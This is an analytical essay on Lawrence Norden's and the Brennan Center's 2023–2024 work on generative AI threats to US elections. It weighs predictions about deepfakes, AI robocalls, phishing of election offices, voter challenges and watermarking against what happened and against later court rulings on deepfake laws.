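# Lawrence Norden's analysis of generative AI threats to the 2024 US election

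## What did Norden write about AI and the 2024 election, and what was his main claim?

Lawrence Norden is an American lawyer who leads the elections and government program at the Brennan Center for Justice, an institute at New York University School of Law. Between October 2023 and May 2024 he published several texts, most of them with co-authors, on how generative AI could affect the US presidential election of November 2024. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code on request. Large language models are the kind that produces text, and they underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of the public worry in those months was about deepfakes, which are recordings and pictures made or altered with AI that convincingly show real people saying or doing things they did not. Norden discussed deepfakes but gave at least as much attention to the offices that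 register voters, run polling places and count ballots.

That emphasis fits his career. The Brennan Center's staff biography, *Lawrence Norden*, credits him as lead author of *The Machinery of Democracy*, a 2006 book on protecting elections that depend on electronic equipment. It also lists articles from 2018 and 2019 on Russian infiltration of election systems and the attacks that could follow. He worked on voting machines and the hacking of county computers before he turned to AI, and he tended to see AI as another risk to those systems.

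Norden's employer, the Brennan Center, calls itself nonpartisan, but it litigates and presses for legislation as well as doing research. Its profile in the National Law Review, *Brennan Center for Justice at NYU School of Law*, describes it as "part think tank, part public interest law firm, part advocacy group". Norden's texts come with recommendations, and the Center had already asked for several of them (federal security rules for the companies that sell election systems, more federal help for small offices). That doesn't make them wrong, but the finding that AI makes the Center's existing agenda more urgent is convenient for an advocacy group, so it deserves a closer look.

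### Who runs American elections

In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Norden explained that the Constitution leaves elections to the states, and that state and local governments run them. He said Congress can set minimum standards for federal elections and provide money, while federal agencies can offer services that states and localities are free to refuse. After Russia targeted election systems in 2016, the main source of federal help was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which gave election officials training, free security services and warnings about threats. This support was in place throughout the 2024 campaign, but Norden told Hendrix that the federal government had dismantled much of it in the year and a half before the interview.

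The local offices are often tiny. The country has nearly 10,000 local election officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023). Nearly half of election offices have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a third have none. Many get their computer support from another part of the county or town government. An office like that has nobody whose job is to notice a copied website or handle a sudden flood of letters, so a technology that merely produces more of both can hurt it badly.

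### The texts and their authors

Norden wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security*, dated October 5, 2023, with Gowri Ramachandran, a Brennan Center colleague. It opened a series of essays that the Center produced with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The two authors interviewed election officials and security experts and examined four kinds of attack:

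- phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that pose as a trusted source to obtain passwords or install harmful software;
- the harmful software itself;
- impersonation of officials, including spoofed websites (copies of official sites made to deceive visitors);
- abuse of open records requests, the legal demands for government documents that an election office must answer.

On October 24, Norden and Harris (2023) published *Tech Titans Must Step Up to Protect Elections*, a short opinion article aimed at technology companies. They argued that federal regulation would not arrive before the election and that the companies should therefore act without it. David Evan Harris, a public scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, became Norden's most regular co-author on the subject.

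Norden's broadest treatment, written under his name alone, is his November 8 statement to a forum on AI convened by Senate leaders. In *AI Insight Forum*, Norden (2023) covered five areas: the information voters receive, election administration, election security, voter suppression and public participation in policymaking. Voter suppression means efforts to stop eligible people from voting, including lies about when, where and how to vote. Under that heading he also raised AI-assisted voter challenges, which are formal claims by private citizens that a registered voter is not eligible. He warned of the "liar's dividend", the advantage a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as AI-generated.

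A legal brief by Norden and Daniel Weiner, another Brennan Center lawyer, followed by early December. *Regulating AI Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Political Arena* asked which deceptive images and recordings a government could restrict without violating the First Amendment. In February 2024 the law and policy site Just Security published *Multiple Threats Converge to Heighten Disinformation Risks to This Year's US Elections*, which it lists among Norden's articles on its *Lawrence Norden* page. The article puts AI last of five reasons for concern, after political and legal attacks on the people who track election falsehoods, better organised domestic networks of election deniers, social media companies' retreat from moderation, and foreign interference. In March Norden wrote an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum on Meta's plans for watermarks, the hidden marks that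 identify a picture as AI-made.

*How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024), the last and most practical of the texts, appeared on May 8, 2024. It is a planner for election officials. Harris and Norden wrote it with Noah Praetz, president of the consulting firm the Elections Group, and Elizabeth Howard.

Norden did not write some of the Brennan Center's other well-known work on AI. Mekela Panditharatne and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa wrote its piece on AI and election disinformation, and Douglas Kriner, Panditharatne and Weiner wrote the one on fake public comments to government agencies. These pieces are easy to mistake for Norden's because he often spoke for the whole project. For example, he was the staff member the Center quoted when it announced the public comments essay in *Technology and Elections Experts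 on AI's Benefits and Dangers to 2024 Elections* (2023).

### AI as an amplifier

Norden makes the same claim in nearly all of this work, most plainly at the end of his Senate statement: "the threats may not be new, but they will become even more dangerous."

People were already sending phishing emails to election offices, copying their websites and lying to voters about polling places, but someone with enough skill had to write each message in decent English and include enough detail about the target to be believed. Norden and Ramachandran argue that generative AI removes most of that work, so more people can attack, more often, with better material. But attackers still face the same defences. Even a password stolen with a clever email isn't enough where the office uses multifactor authentication, because the thief also needs the worker's phone or another device. If software corrupts a vote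 count, officials can still check it against the paper ballots. The first remedy is therefore to finish the security work that experts in government and universities had, in Norden and Ramachandran's words, "been urging for over a decade".

Norden and Ramachandran reported that 93 percent of voters cast paper ballots in 2022, but eight states still required no audit of the count after an election. Only five required the most rigorous kind, a risk-limiting audit, which uses statistics to decide how many ballots officials must check to confirm the outcome. Only one election office website in four used a .gov address, which only verified government bodies can obtain. Gaps of that size made carrying out earlier recommendations a fairly demanding programme, although repeating them sounds complacent as a response to a new technology.

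Norden openly borrowed the idea from Ron Rivest, an MIT cryptographer who reviewed the October brief. Norden and Ramachandran quoted Rivest as saying, "Generative AI is really an amplifier." He meant that it lets an adversary produce more high-quality output with less effort.

Norden borrowed more loosely from his other source, Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard. In his statement, Norden credited Schneier (whom he mistakenly placed at MIT) with the view that AI will increase the "speed, scale, scope and sophistication" of threats to democracy. Harris and colleagues repeated the line six months later and named the right university. But in *Will AI Hack Our Democracy?*, Schneier (2023) used "hacking" to mean tricks that follow the letter of a rule and defeat its purpose, such as tax loopholes, gerrymandering and tiny clauses slipped into legislation to benefit one company. He hardly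 mentioned attacks on elections. He also expected AI to hack public policy "in a way unlike anything that's come before", which is close to the opposite of "the threats may not be new".

Schneier and Norden agree about remedies. Schneier argued that reforms that make a system fairer for people also make it harder for any hacker, human or AI, to exploit. Norden's advice to election offices follows similar reasoning. Schneier's argument therefore gives decent support to Norden's recommendations but very little to his predictions.

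In 2023, the claim rested on little evidence, most of it expert opinion. The nearest thing to a measurement in the October brief came from the network security company Zscaler, which reported a 47 percent rise in phishing attacks in 2022 and named AI as a major cause. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and it is hard to believe that the cruder tools available earlier drove most of the year's growth. Zscaler also sells protection against phishing. The argument that AI lowers attackers' costs is persuasive without the figure, but nobody had shown how much it had already lowered them.

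Norden and Ramachandran acknowledged that AI also helps defenders by improving the filters that catch malicious email and the tools that recognise harmful software. They quoted Jeremy Epstein of the National Science Foundation on the balance between attack and defence: "The net outcome is wildly uncertain." If so, "even more dangerous" is a judgment about the near term, when small offices face the new attacks before they can get the new defences.

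Norden did not think old remedies would cover everything. He and Ramachandran wrote that the answers to impersonation were "both more complicated and novel" than the answers to break-ins. Open records requests raise a similar problem. When activists sent the same copied letter to many counties, state officials could draft one reply for all of them. Once AI produces many letters that are all worded differently, a single reply no longer works, and offices need a different kind of defence. In his Senate statement, Norden went further and imagined systems that would converse with voters, read their emotions and adjust their arguments to keep them from voting. That is hard to describe as an old threat made easier to carry out, though he placed it "in time", not in 2024.

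Norden's view of AI as an amplifier of deception also shaped his legal proposals. A law that covered only AI would miss deception produced by other means, so Weiner and Norden wanted labels on campaign advertisements that use any convincing manipulated media to show events that never happened, whether made with AI or ordinary editing software. They cited the 2020 video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, which was altered without AI to make her seem drunk.

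The May 2024 planner is based on the closest thing Norden had to a trial of his advice, a tabletop exercise in which officials rehearsed their response to a simulated emergency. The Arizona secretary of state's office held it on December 15 and 16, 2023, with the Brennan Center and two other organisations, and people from 14 of the state's 15 counties took part. Among other tricks, they faced AI-written messages that asked for their login details and a cloned voice that ordered them to keep polling places open, all made with free or cheap tools. Encouragingly, Harris and colleagues reported that by the second day many participants were asking callers for credentials and confirming instructions through group chats they had set up themselves, neither of which required new technology.

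The exercise provides less evidence about whether the standard security measures work. Each team had a limited budget for protections, and if a team bought anti-phishing training, the organisers removed the phishing attack from its scenario. The training's success was therefore built into the exercise, which could not test whether the training would have stopped a well-made AI message.

### Different readers, different tone

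Norden's level of alarm varied with his audience, sometimes within weeks. In their October 5 brief, Norden and Ramachandran reported that the security experts they interviewed believed election offices nationwide could effectively counter the AI-related cybersecurity risks of 2024, since these resembled the risks of the past two decades. On October 24, Norden and Harris told readers that "we can expect an AI-amplified assault on our election systems" and ended by accusing technology companies of unleashing "unprecedented threats to our democracy". On November 8, Norden told senators in writing that the threats might not be new.

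These claims are partly compatible. An assault is an attempt, so one can expect many assaults and still believe that a prepared office will withstand them. The October brief was calm about break-ins, while the opinion article dwelt on impersonation. The brief was also alarmed about impersonation, and called generative AI "a major and immediate threat" to election offices because the technology imitates trusted voices so well. The word "unprecedented" is harder to defend. It may be true of the scale of the threats, but someone who read only the opinion article would get a different picture from a county clerk who read the planner, where Harris and colleagues called the Arizona scenarios "frightening for their realism but also reassuring".

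The difference matters because Norden had heard that alarm could itself do harm. David Triplett, the elections manager of Ramsey County, Minnesota, told Norden and Ramachandran he wondered whether all the talk of AI's power was "fueling even more paranoia and confusion" about whether elections can be trusted. They published his concern and said it seemed valid. There are reasons to use frightening language in an opinion article meant to push rich companies to act, but voters read it too, and "assault on our election systems" is the kind of phrase that worried Triplett.

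Norden predicted that many people would use AI to attack the election, and that election offices that had done the basic security work would mostly withstand those attacks. He did not quantify either prediction, and the two need to be checked separately against the events of 2024.

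## How did he expect AI to mislead or deter voters, and what happened?

Norden expected AI to reach voters through fake recordings of candidates, large amounts of false text, and lies and paperwork that would keep people from voting. Examples of each appeared in 2024. There is much less evidence that any of them changed turnout or whom people voted for.

### Fake recordings of candidates

Norden gave senators two examples from 2023. On the eve of Chicago's mayoral election that February, a fake recording circulated in which the candidate Paul Vallas seemed to shrug off police killings. Fake audio of Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-Western party Progressive Slovakia, went viral shortly before Slovakia's parliamentary election on September 30. According to Weiner and Norden, he appeared to discuss rigging the vote and doubling the price of beer. Other fake clips included a disclosure that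 AI had made them, but only 15 seconds into a 20-second recording.

Timing matters because rebuttals are slow. A campaign has to notice the fake, show that it is one, and get the denial to the people who heard the clip. A fake recording of Keir Starmer, then leader of the British opposition, drew 1.5 million views on X within a few days, so a clip released two days before a vote can easily spread faster than the correction. Slovakia's rules made this worse because they call for the media and politicians to stay silent in the last 48 hours. Facebook's policy on manipulated media covered only video, so it didn't apply to fake audio.

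Neither case shows that a fake swung an election. Šimečka's party narrowly lost to a pro-Kremlin rival, but Weiner and Norden reported only that some commentators speculated the fake had affected the result, and Norden told the senators only that it "possibly" had. Vallas finished first in the February round, which came after the fake, and lost the April runoff.

In 2024 the main target was Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* attributes several deepfakes of her to Russian operatives, including one that Elon Musk shared on X, but it appears to be wrong about that one. Law360's *Kohls v. Bonta et al* attributes the viral video Musk shared to Christopher Kohls, an American content creator who later sued California over its deepfake laws. Kohls had called his video a parody, but Musk's post left that out. The Brennan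 Center's other example, a fabricated video that accused Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, of assault, is better supported. A former Florida deputy sheriff living in Russia helped make and spread that video.

The Center found no measurable effect on the result from any of this, and the Atlantic Council (2024) observed that people treated most deepfakes more as memes than as evidence. Norden correctly predicted that the fakes would appear, but the danger he forecast, a last-minute fake that nobody could answer in time, did not decide the presidential race.

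He also told senators to expect the liar's dividend, which he said was already visible in the war between Israel and Hamas. An example came in August 2024, when Donald Trump falsely claimed that Harris had used AI to invent the crowd at her rally at Detroit's airport. The claim collapsed quickly because thousands of people had attended, and reporters and supporters had filmed the crowd from many angles. A politician caught on a single recording in a private room would have a much better chance of dismissing it as fake. Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* notes that elections in 2024 brought confusion over whether audio of politicians was authentic.

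Labeling fakes doesn't help when a liar dismisses a genuine recording as fake. Norden's more relevant proposal was the digital signature, a code that lets viewers check who issued a recording and whether anyone has changed it since. But a signature helps only if the person who made the recording chose to add one, and someone who secretly tapes a politician may not want to sign it.

### Floods of text

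Norden thought Congress was paying too much attention to pictures and sound. He wrote that large language models could be "similarly destructive" because they could fill websites, social media accounts and robocalls with falsehoods faster than people could. They could also produce so much material that a platform's software would rank a false story as popular. He cited a demonstration by Poynter, a journalism institute, that AI could build an entire fake news site in minutes. He considered this especially risky in a country where millions of eligible voters live in counties without a lasting local newspaper.

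Foreign campaigns did roughly what he described. Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025), in *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, reported that foreign adversaries set up copycat news sites filled with what appeared to be AI-written stories, while candidates and their supporters used AI to build networks of bots. Just Security counted hundreds of unreliable AI-generated news sites across the 2024 elections and reported that American intelligence agencies had identified generative AI in Russian and Iranian interference. The Atlantic Council identified Doppelganger, a Russian operation that imitated real news outlets, as the clearest user of AI among the operations the Justice Department disrupted in September 2024.

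All of this measures output rather than readership. Doppelganger's operators promoted some of their sites through social media advertisements, which they also made with AI. Generative AI had made the articles nearly free, but the operators still had to pay for an audience, a cost that Norden's argument about volume barely addresses. He did suggest that volume alone could trick the ranking software into bringing in readers, but the Doppelganger evidence doesn't show that this worked.

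### Keeping people from voting

Norden warned that people could suppress votes by using AI to spread false voting times and places, or to fake a disaster at a polling place or a scene of election workers turning voters away. Activists could also use it to file voter challenges in bulk. More speculatively, he warned that chatbots might eventually talk individual voters out of voting.

The first serious American case came within three months of his statement. Just before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell them to "save your vote" for November. According to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024), the audio reportedly cost one dollar and took less than 20 minutes to make. New Hampshire's attorney general estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls.

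Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million, and Lingo, a company that carried the calls, settled for $1 million, as Truthout reported. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of the state's criminal charges, which included voter suppression. Biden, whose name was not on the ballot, won the primary easily on write-in votes. The calls failed to defeat the write-in campaign they targeted, but the number of people who stayed home can't be determined from the result.

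The robocall that imitated Biden fits Norden's idea of AI as an amplifier rather well. During Texas's 2020 presidential primary, robocalls that were not known to use AI told people that voting would take place a day later than it did. With AI, a caller could add Biden's voice to this old trick at almost no cost. Within weeks of the Biden call, the FCC confirmed that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls covered cloned voices. Political calls to landlines remained legal without consent, however, and landline users are disproportionately over 65.

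The faked disasters were not a notable feature of the general election. Hoax bomb threats, which required no convincing fake images, briefly emptied a few polling places in Georgia on Election Day, and the FBI said many of the threats nationwide appeared to come from Russian email domains.

Norden's account of false voting information was also mostly about people who lie deliberately. But a voter can miss a deadline because a chatbot gave a wrong answer, even if nobody meant to deceive them. Just Security cites research by the Center for Democracy & Technology and others in which leading chatbots answered more than a third of election questions incorrectly.

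### How a computer mistakes one voter for another

Mass voter challenges also predate generative AI. Before the 2022 election, a handful of Georgia activists challenged nearly 100,000 registrations, largely by comparing the voter roll with lists such as the national change-of-address file. Norden predicted that people would use AI to gather more lists, match them against the roll and fill in the forms.

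The Brennan Center's 2024 brief describes EagleAI, a tool for challenging voter registrations. It compares voters with sources including business addresses, prison data and obituaries scraped from funeral homes' websites, and users can then prepare a challenge in a few clicks. It can also store the forms until the last day for filing, which leaves officials little time to check them. At least one Georgia county approved the tool for maintaining its own voter rolls. Its makers advertise "the use of AI", but the Center describes it only as "seemingly" driven by AI.

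Such matching can produce false matches for any common name. Suppose Georgia has 300 registered voters named James Wilson and Florida has 400, which makes 300 × 400 = 120,000 possible pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, then about five or six pairs (120,000 ÷ 21,900) will share a full date of birth by chance. Software that treats each of these pairs as one man who has moved to Florida will challenge five or six Georgians who never left. If the Florida list gives only a year of birth, almost all 300 Georgians will match somebody.

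Faster software repeats this error across more names and more lists, and election staff and voters have to sort out the results. Panditharatne and colleagues confirm that activists used AI systems in voter suppression efforts in 2024. That supports Norden's prediction about the method, but activists had already challenged voters on an enormous scale in 2022, so the use of AI two years later doesn't establish that it made matters worse. Either way, the sensible remedy is to restrict the evidence a challenger may use, as Norden wanted. The 2024 brief recommended requiring firsthand knowledge of the voter, which would rule out database matching.

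### Chatbots that adapt to the voter

Norden's most futuristic warning in 2023 was about chatbots that would tailor their arguments to each voter based on the person's tone, mannerisms and demographic profile. The Brennan Center's April 2024 brief was more cautious about how well chatbots could persuade people, since partisanship and motivated reasoning strongly shape people's beliefs. But it argued that even a small effect could matter across millions of conversations. It also suggested that a chatbot people had bonded with might persuade them more subtly over a long period.

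The brief also acknowledged that AI was still fairly imprecise at detecting emotions, and that at least one study had cast doubt on how well OpenAI's GPT-4 could tailor messages to particular voters.

Researchers have since shown that a conversation with AI can shift people's political opinions. But someone trying to suppress votes would need people to stay in the conversation, which is easier to arrange in an experiment than with strangers who can hang up. Persuading people to change their minds about a policy is also different from persuading them not to vote. Still, given these findings, it would be unwise to dismiss Norden's scenario as far-fetched.

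### Labels, bans and the First Amendment

Norden's main legal remedy was to require labels on campaign advertisements that present invented events as real. Weiner and Norden made exceptions for parody and news. They modeled the proposal on the federal rules for broadcast advertisements that refer to a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and wanted to extend this approach online. They reserved bans for the worst material, such as fakes that mislead people about when, where or how to vote. They also saw a strong case for banning fake scenes of fraud meant to discredit a result.

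Weiner and Norden took the free-speech objection seriously. Manipulated media can be satire, art or commentary, and under American law the government cannot punish even a deliberate lie simply because it is a lie. It needs a separate justification and a rule that fits that justification. They thought transparency rules would "usually be easiest to defend in court".

That prediction has fared badly so far. On January 30, 2026, a federal judge struck down a Hawaii law that banned deceptive political deepfakes unless they carried a disclaimer. *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes her reasons. The law punished people for creating only a risk of harm, whereas defamation and fraud typically require actual harm. It therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, the test under which a restriction on speech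 must serve a compelling purpose and go no further than necessary. The judge thought Hawaii could rebut fakes and teach voters to recognise them instead. She was not persuaded by the state's expert, who argued, as Norden does about late releases, that deepfakes spread too fast for rebuttal.

Hawaii's law, which satirists challenged, required a disclaimer to stay on screen throughout a video, in letters at least as large as any others, and carried criminal penalties. Weiner and Norden could fairly say that they had proposed something milder. The Montana case is harder for them to answer because it involved paid campaign advertising, where they thought regulation safest. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, describes a law that required disclosures on deepfake campaign material. In September 2026 a federal judge barred the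 state from enforcing it against a former legislator and a political action committee, a group that raises and spends money on elections. The order protects only those who sued. Lutey (2026), in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, reported that it cleared the way for advertisements they had planned for that autumn's legislative races.

Broader bans have also failed. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but he struck down its law. One of his reasons could also defeat Weiner and Norden's proposed ban on fake scenes of fraud. Mendez held that California's law favoured one viewpoint over another because it punished fakes that might undermine confidence in an election but not those that might increase it. A companion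 law aimed at platforms failed under Section 230, the federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The *Kohls v. Bonta* page of HLLI, the group that represents Kohls, shows that California's appeal was still in briefing in March 2026.

Even the narrowest kind of ban is now in doubt. Within 60 days of an election, Minnesota prohibits people from spreading information about voting that they know is false if they intend to stop someone from voting. The Brennan Center's 2024 brief listed Minnesota among the states with the kind of law it recommended. But in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (2026), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed with a lower court's refusal to block the law. It held that false statements about voting are not a traditional category of unprotected speech, and that the law lacked an essential element of fraud,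 a victim who acts on the lie.

The speakers in that case were expressing a legal opinion that the state constitution bars some felons on supervised release from voting, despite a statute that lets them. A cloned voice giving the wrong election date would be much harder to defend, and the Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. But the Eighth Circuit read that sentence to mean that states may do so only where the First Amendment otherwise allows it.

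Minnesota has a separate ban on election deepfakes, which remains in effect without a ruling on its constitutionality. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the same appeals court refused in February to suspend the ban because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that X could not pursue its Section 230 claim because the company had not shown that it was likely to violate the ban.

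### Watermarks and the companies' pledge

In his IEEE Spectrum article, Norden argued that Meta's plan for labeling AI images was weak. Meta proposed to detect the watermarks that other companies' image generators would add, and to label those images on its platforms. This works only if the watermark stays on the image. In a 2024 critique for the Brennan Center, which CyberScoop credits to Norden and Harris, the two wrote that anyone could remove the most widely adopted watermark in seconds. They also criticized companies, including Meta, for giving away AI models when they cannot see how people use them. A forger can run such a model without adding a watermark, so the labels will mostly appear on images from people who weren't trying to hide anything.

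The technology has only partly improved since. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI detector can’t catch its own cropped fakes* describes a Reuters analysis in which Meta's newer detector missed some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. In August 2026, a California law began requiring AI companies to mark the images their tools generate. Norden told Hendrix that the law did not require marks that other companies' tools could read, and he wanted a common standard.

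Text is even harder to mark. Some AI companies now make their models very slightly favour certain words, which leaves a statistical pattern that software can detect. That month, Mike Masnick objected at Techdirt that the European law behind this practice addressed a threat that had never really materialised, and that the burden would fall mostly on legitimate users.

Norden and Harris's critique was mainly about the AI Elections Accord, eight voluntary commitments that technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024. Twenty companies signed at first, and the total eventually reached 27. The signatories promised, among other things, to develop watermarks, detect deceptive content and tell the public what they were doing. Norden and Harris complained that the pledge left out AI-generated text and set no benchmarks, and asked for monthly reports with figures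 on staff, spending and removals.

A year later, Abdiaziz Ahmed, a technology policy strategist at the Brennan Center, emailed the companies to ask for evidence of progress (Brennan Center 2025). The Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) combined their answers with two earlier rounds of reporting, one to Senator Mark Warner and one for the accord's website. Only 12 of the 27 companies answered the Center, though 85 percent had given Warner some information. Across the three rounds, the companies' reports addressed on average about two-thirds of the commitments.

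These figures show how much the companies disclosed more reliably than how they behaved. According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the auditors accepted every claim without checking it, and 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report. A company could therefore fail because it hadn't reported its good work, or pass by describing mediocre work in detail. The audit supports Norden and Harris's complaint that outsiders would have no way to judge whether the companies had kept their promises.

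The accord's one-year term ended in February 2025. In June 2026 Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) asked companies to commit to it for future elections. Two months later Norden told Hendrix that, as far as he could tell, the accord's website had disappeared.

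## How did he expect AI to be used against election offices, and what happened?

Norden expected attackers to use AI to trick election workers, impersonate them to voters, and overwhelm their offices with requests and phone calls. Very little of this came to light in 2024. The best-known fake about an election office that autumn was a Russian video of someone tearing up ballots, and news accounts give no sign that its makers used AI.

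### Why he worried about local offices

Voters rely on election offices for information about polling places, deadlines and results, which makes the offices worth impersonating. The offices are also poorly equipped to rebut a fake. When a deepfake in March 2023 showed Senator Elizabeth Warren calling for restrictions on voting by Republicans, she had a press staff and a large following to help her deny it. Many local election officials have no press officer, as Norden and Ramachandran pointed out in the Brennan Center's October 2023 brief.

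Harris and colleagues added a subtler reason, which is that few voters know election procedure well enough to notice what is wrong with a fake announcement. When a fake Volodymyr Zelenskyy told Ukrainian troops to lay down their weapons in 2022, people saw through it quickly, partly because they knew the man and the order was absurd. A fake county clerk announcing that a drop box has moved would be harder to spot, because the clerk isn't famous and the announcement is plausible. Even a clumsy fake of such an announcement could do more harm than a flawless fake of an outrageous one. This is probably the best argument Norden and his co-authors had, because it doesn't depend on the quality of the technology.

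### Phishing and cloned voices

The model for an attack on election workers is Russia's operation in 2016. A few days before the presidential election, Russian military intelligence attacked a company that supplied election systems, created email addresses that looked like the company's, and wrote to 122 local election officials. The attachments contained malware, and the National Security Agency concluded that anyone who opened one would give the hackers unlimited access to the computer. The FBI later confirmed that the hackers had broken into two county election departments. In Washington County, Florida, they reached voter files, though there is no evidence they tampered with the files or the count.

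Russia did this without generative AI. AI makes such emails easier to write, and it can also imitate voices. Software can clone a voice from less than 30 seconds of audio, according to Norden and Ramachandran, and most election officials speak in public as part of their job.

Norden was also concerned about the number of phishing emails AI could produce, even if each was no more convincing than the Russian emails of 2016. If an attacker wrote to all 10,000 or so local election officials and got into offices at the 2016 rate of two for every 122 emails, about 160 offices would be breached. The true figure would probably be lower because many offices now have better defences. Phishing was already growing before ChatGPT existed. Harris and colleagues cite a 291 percent rise in phishing emails in Arizona ahead of its 2022 primary.

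In one of their scenarios, an email that appears to come from the state or the Department of Homeland Security asks election staff to set up two-factor authentication. This is especially nasty because security trainers tell staff to do the same thing.

Norden and Ramachandran were less worried about new kinds of malware. They described BlackMamba, a demonstration program that uses AI to generate new code for itself each time it runs, records what the user types, and asks ChatGPT to pick out the passwords. Some of the experts they interviewed did not consider it particularly dangerous for elections. AI can also help defenders by improving email filters, and a language model could learn to flag the unsafe websites that fraudulent messages link to. But an attacker might corrupt the defensive software, and an office without technical staff needs someone else to choose, install and monitor it.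 Norden and Ramachandran therefore wanted the government to pay for such tools and help offices use them.

### Copied websites, doctored records and jammed phones

Before the 2020 election, the FBI identified dozens of websites that imitated federal and state election sites. An attacker can give an AI tool the code of a real site and get scores of copies. In one scenario from Harris and colleagues, a copy of a county's site publishes invented records of how named people voted, and groups from both parties react with outrage.

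Norden and Ramachandran also warned that people could use open records requests to get genuine records and doctor them. An activist could obtain footage of election workers and alter it to make them appear to destroy ballots. A forger could change the names on a certificate of electors, the document that lists a state's presidential electors, and keep the real watermark. Norden and Ramachandran suggested that election offices post the unaltered originals online, or that states keep them all in one place, as Hawaii does. They admitted that some overburdened offices couldn't manage to post theirs.

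The requests burden election offices even when nobody doctors the results. More than half of the officials in a 2023 poll were concerned about harassment through bad-faith requests, and Mark Earley, who runs elections in Leon County, Florida, told Norden and Ramachandran that he feared AI would make this worse.

Phone lines are similarly vulnerable. In August 2023 the talk show host Charlie Kirk urged people to "break the phone lines" of New Hampshire's secretary of state over a false rumour about Donald Trump's place on the ballot, and hundreds of calls followed. Harris and colleagues imagined an automated version in which callers use names from the voter roll and ask about polling hours. Staff couldn't just hang up, because any caller might be a real voter.

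Norden and his co-authors recommended protecting web forms with CAPTCHA tests, which are puzzles meant to tell people from software. Norden and Ramachandran conceded that AI was getting better at solving them. For phones, the advice was to keep a separate, confidential set of numbers for staff, which doesn't stop a flood of calls but lets the office keep working.

### The exercises in Arizona and five other states

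The Arizona exercise of December 2023 presented many of these attacks to the people who would have to deal with them. It took place in Mesa, near Phoenix. The Arizona Secretary of State's *Arizona SOS holds first in a series of Statewide Elections Security Tabletop* lists CISA, the FBI, OpenAI and Microsoft among the attendees. Most participants sat in ten teams of eight to ten people, and each team had to protect a made-up county on a limited budget.

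At a training for Arizona election workers, Secretary of State Adrian Fontes welcomed them in a video that was fake. According to Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024*, he told them so only at the end. During the training, voicemails in the cloned voices of his staff told them to keep polling places open, citing a court order that didn't exist. Artificial voters called to complain that their ballots had not arrived. CyberScoop's *Training days* describes a cloned voice that asked for passwords to voter registration databases and a fake video of someone from an election nonprofit throwing ballots in the garbage.

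The experience left participants checking whatever they were told. By the end of the second day, Dana Lewis, the recorder of Pinal County, summed up her state of mind as "Trust no one." Constance Hargrove, the elections director of Pima County, went home and told her staff that if an email didn't sound like her, they should walk to her office and ask. A second fake Fontes closed the event and fooled nobody, but it was easy to spot because it said he was leaving to watch his son play ice hockey on a frozen lake in Phoenix.

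All this is thin evidence. There was no comparison group, and the organisers didn't publish how many teams obeyed the false court order or how many would have done so a day later. People who have spent a day falling for tricks in a hotel ballroom will naturally expect more of them, but that doesn't show whether they were still checking eleven months later, on a busy election night.

Suspicion can also do harm, which the published accounts leave out. Courts sometimes extend voting hours, and a poll worker who ignores a genuine order will turn away people who have a right to vote. Giving poll workers a number to call to check such orders is much better than telling them to trust no one.

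*Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration* (Jackson, Weil and Adler, 2024) described a gentler set of exercises, which the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, ran between April and July 2024 in Georgia, Pennsylvania, Michigan, North Carolina and Ohio. Teams discussed how they would respond to each problem, while a group of "disruptors" thought up new ones.

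These officials quickly dismissed the fake order from the state. They said major policy changes don't arrive by personal phone call, and some would not believe such a call until colleagues in other jurisdictions had confirmed it in a group chat. They thought someone was more likely to impersonate a local official in a call to temporary poll workers. Their confidence may have been justified, since they already had group chats like those that participants in Arizona set up during the exercise. But the Arizona exercise was a harder test, because participants had to react to a familiar voice on the phone, while these officials were describing what they would do. No score from the exercise was published.

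Election officials took a flood of fake complaints more seriously and thought it likely. One official already sent email complaints to a special inbox and answered them in batches. Others expected to recognize an attack by a sudden wave of similar requests. That would work against a careless attacker, but if the requests all differed, as Norden feared, the office would still have to read every one.

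Jackson and colleagues agreed with Norden that AI mostly makes old problems worse. Some of their most disruptive scenarios needed little AI. For example, someone could put baking soda in ballots and leave them in a drop box, and officials might have to delay the count until they knew the powder was safe.

### Defences that don't depend on spotting the fake

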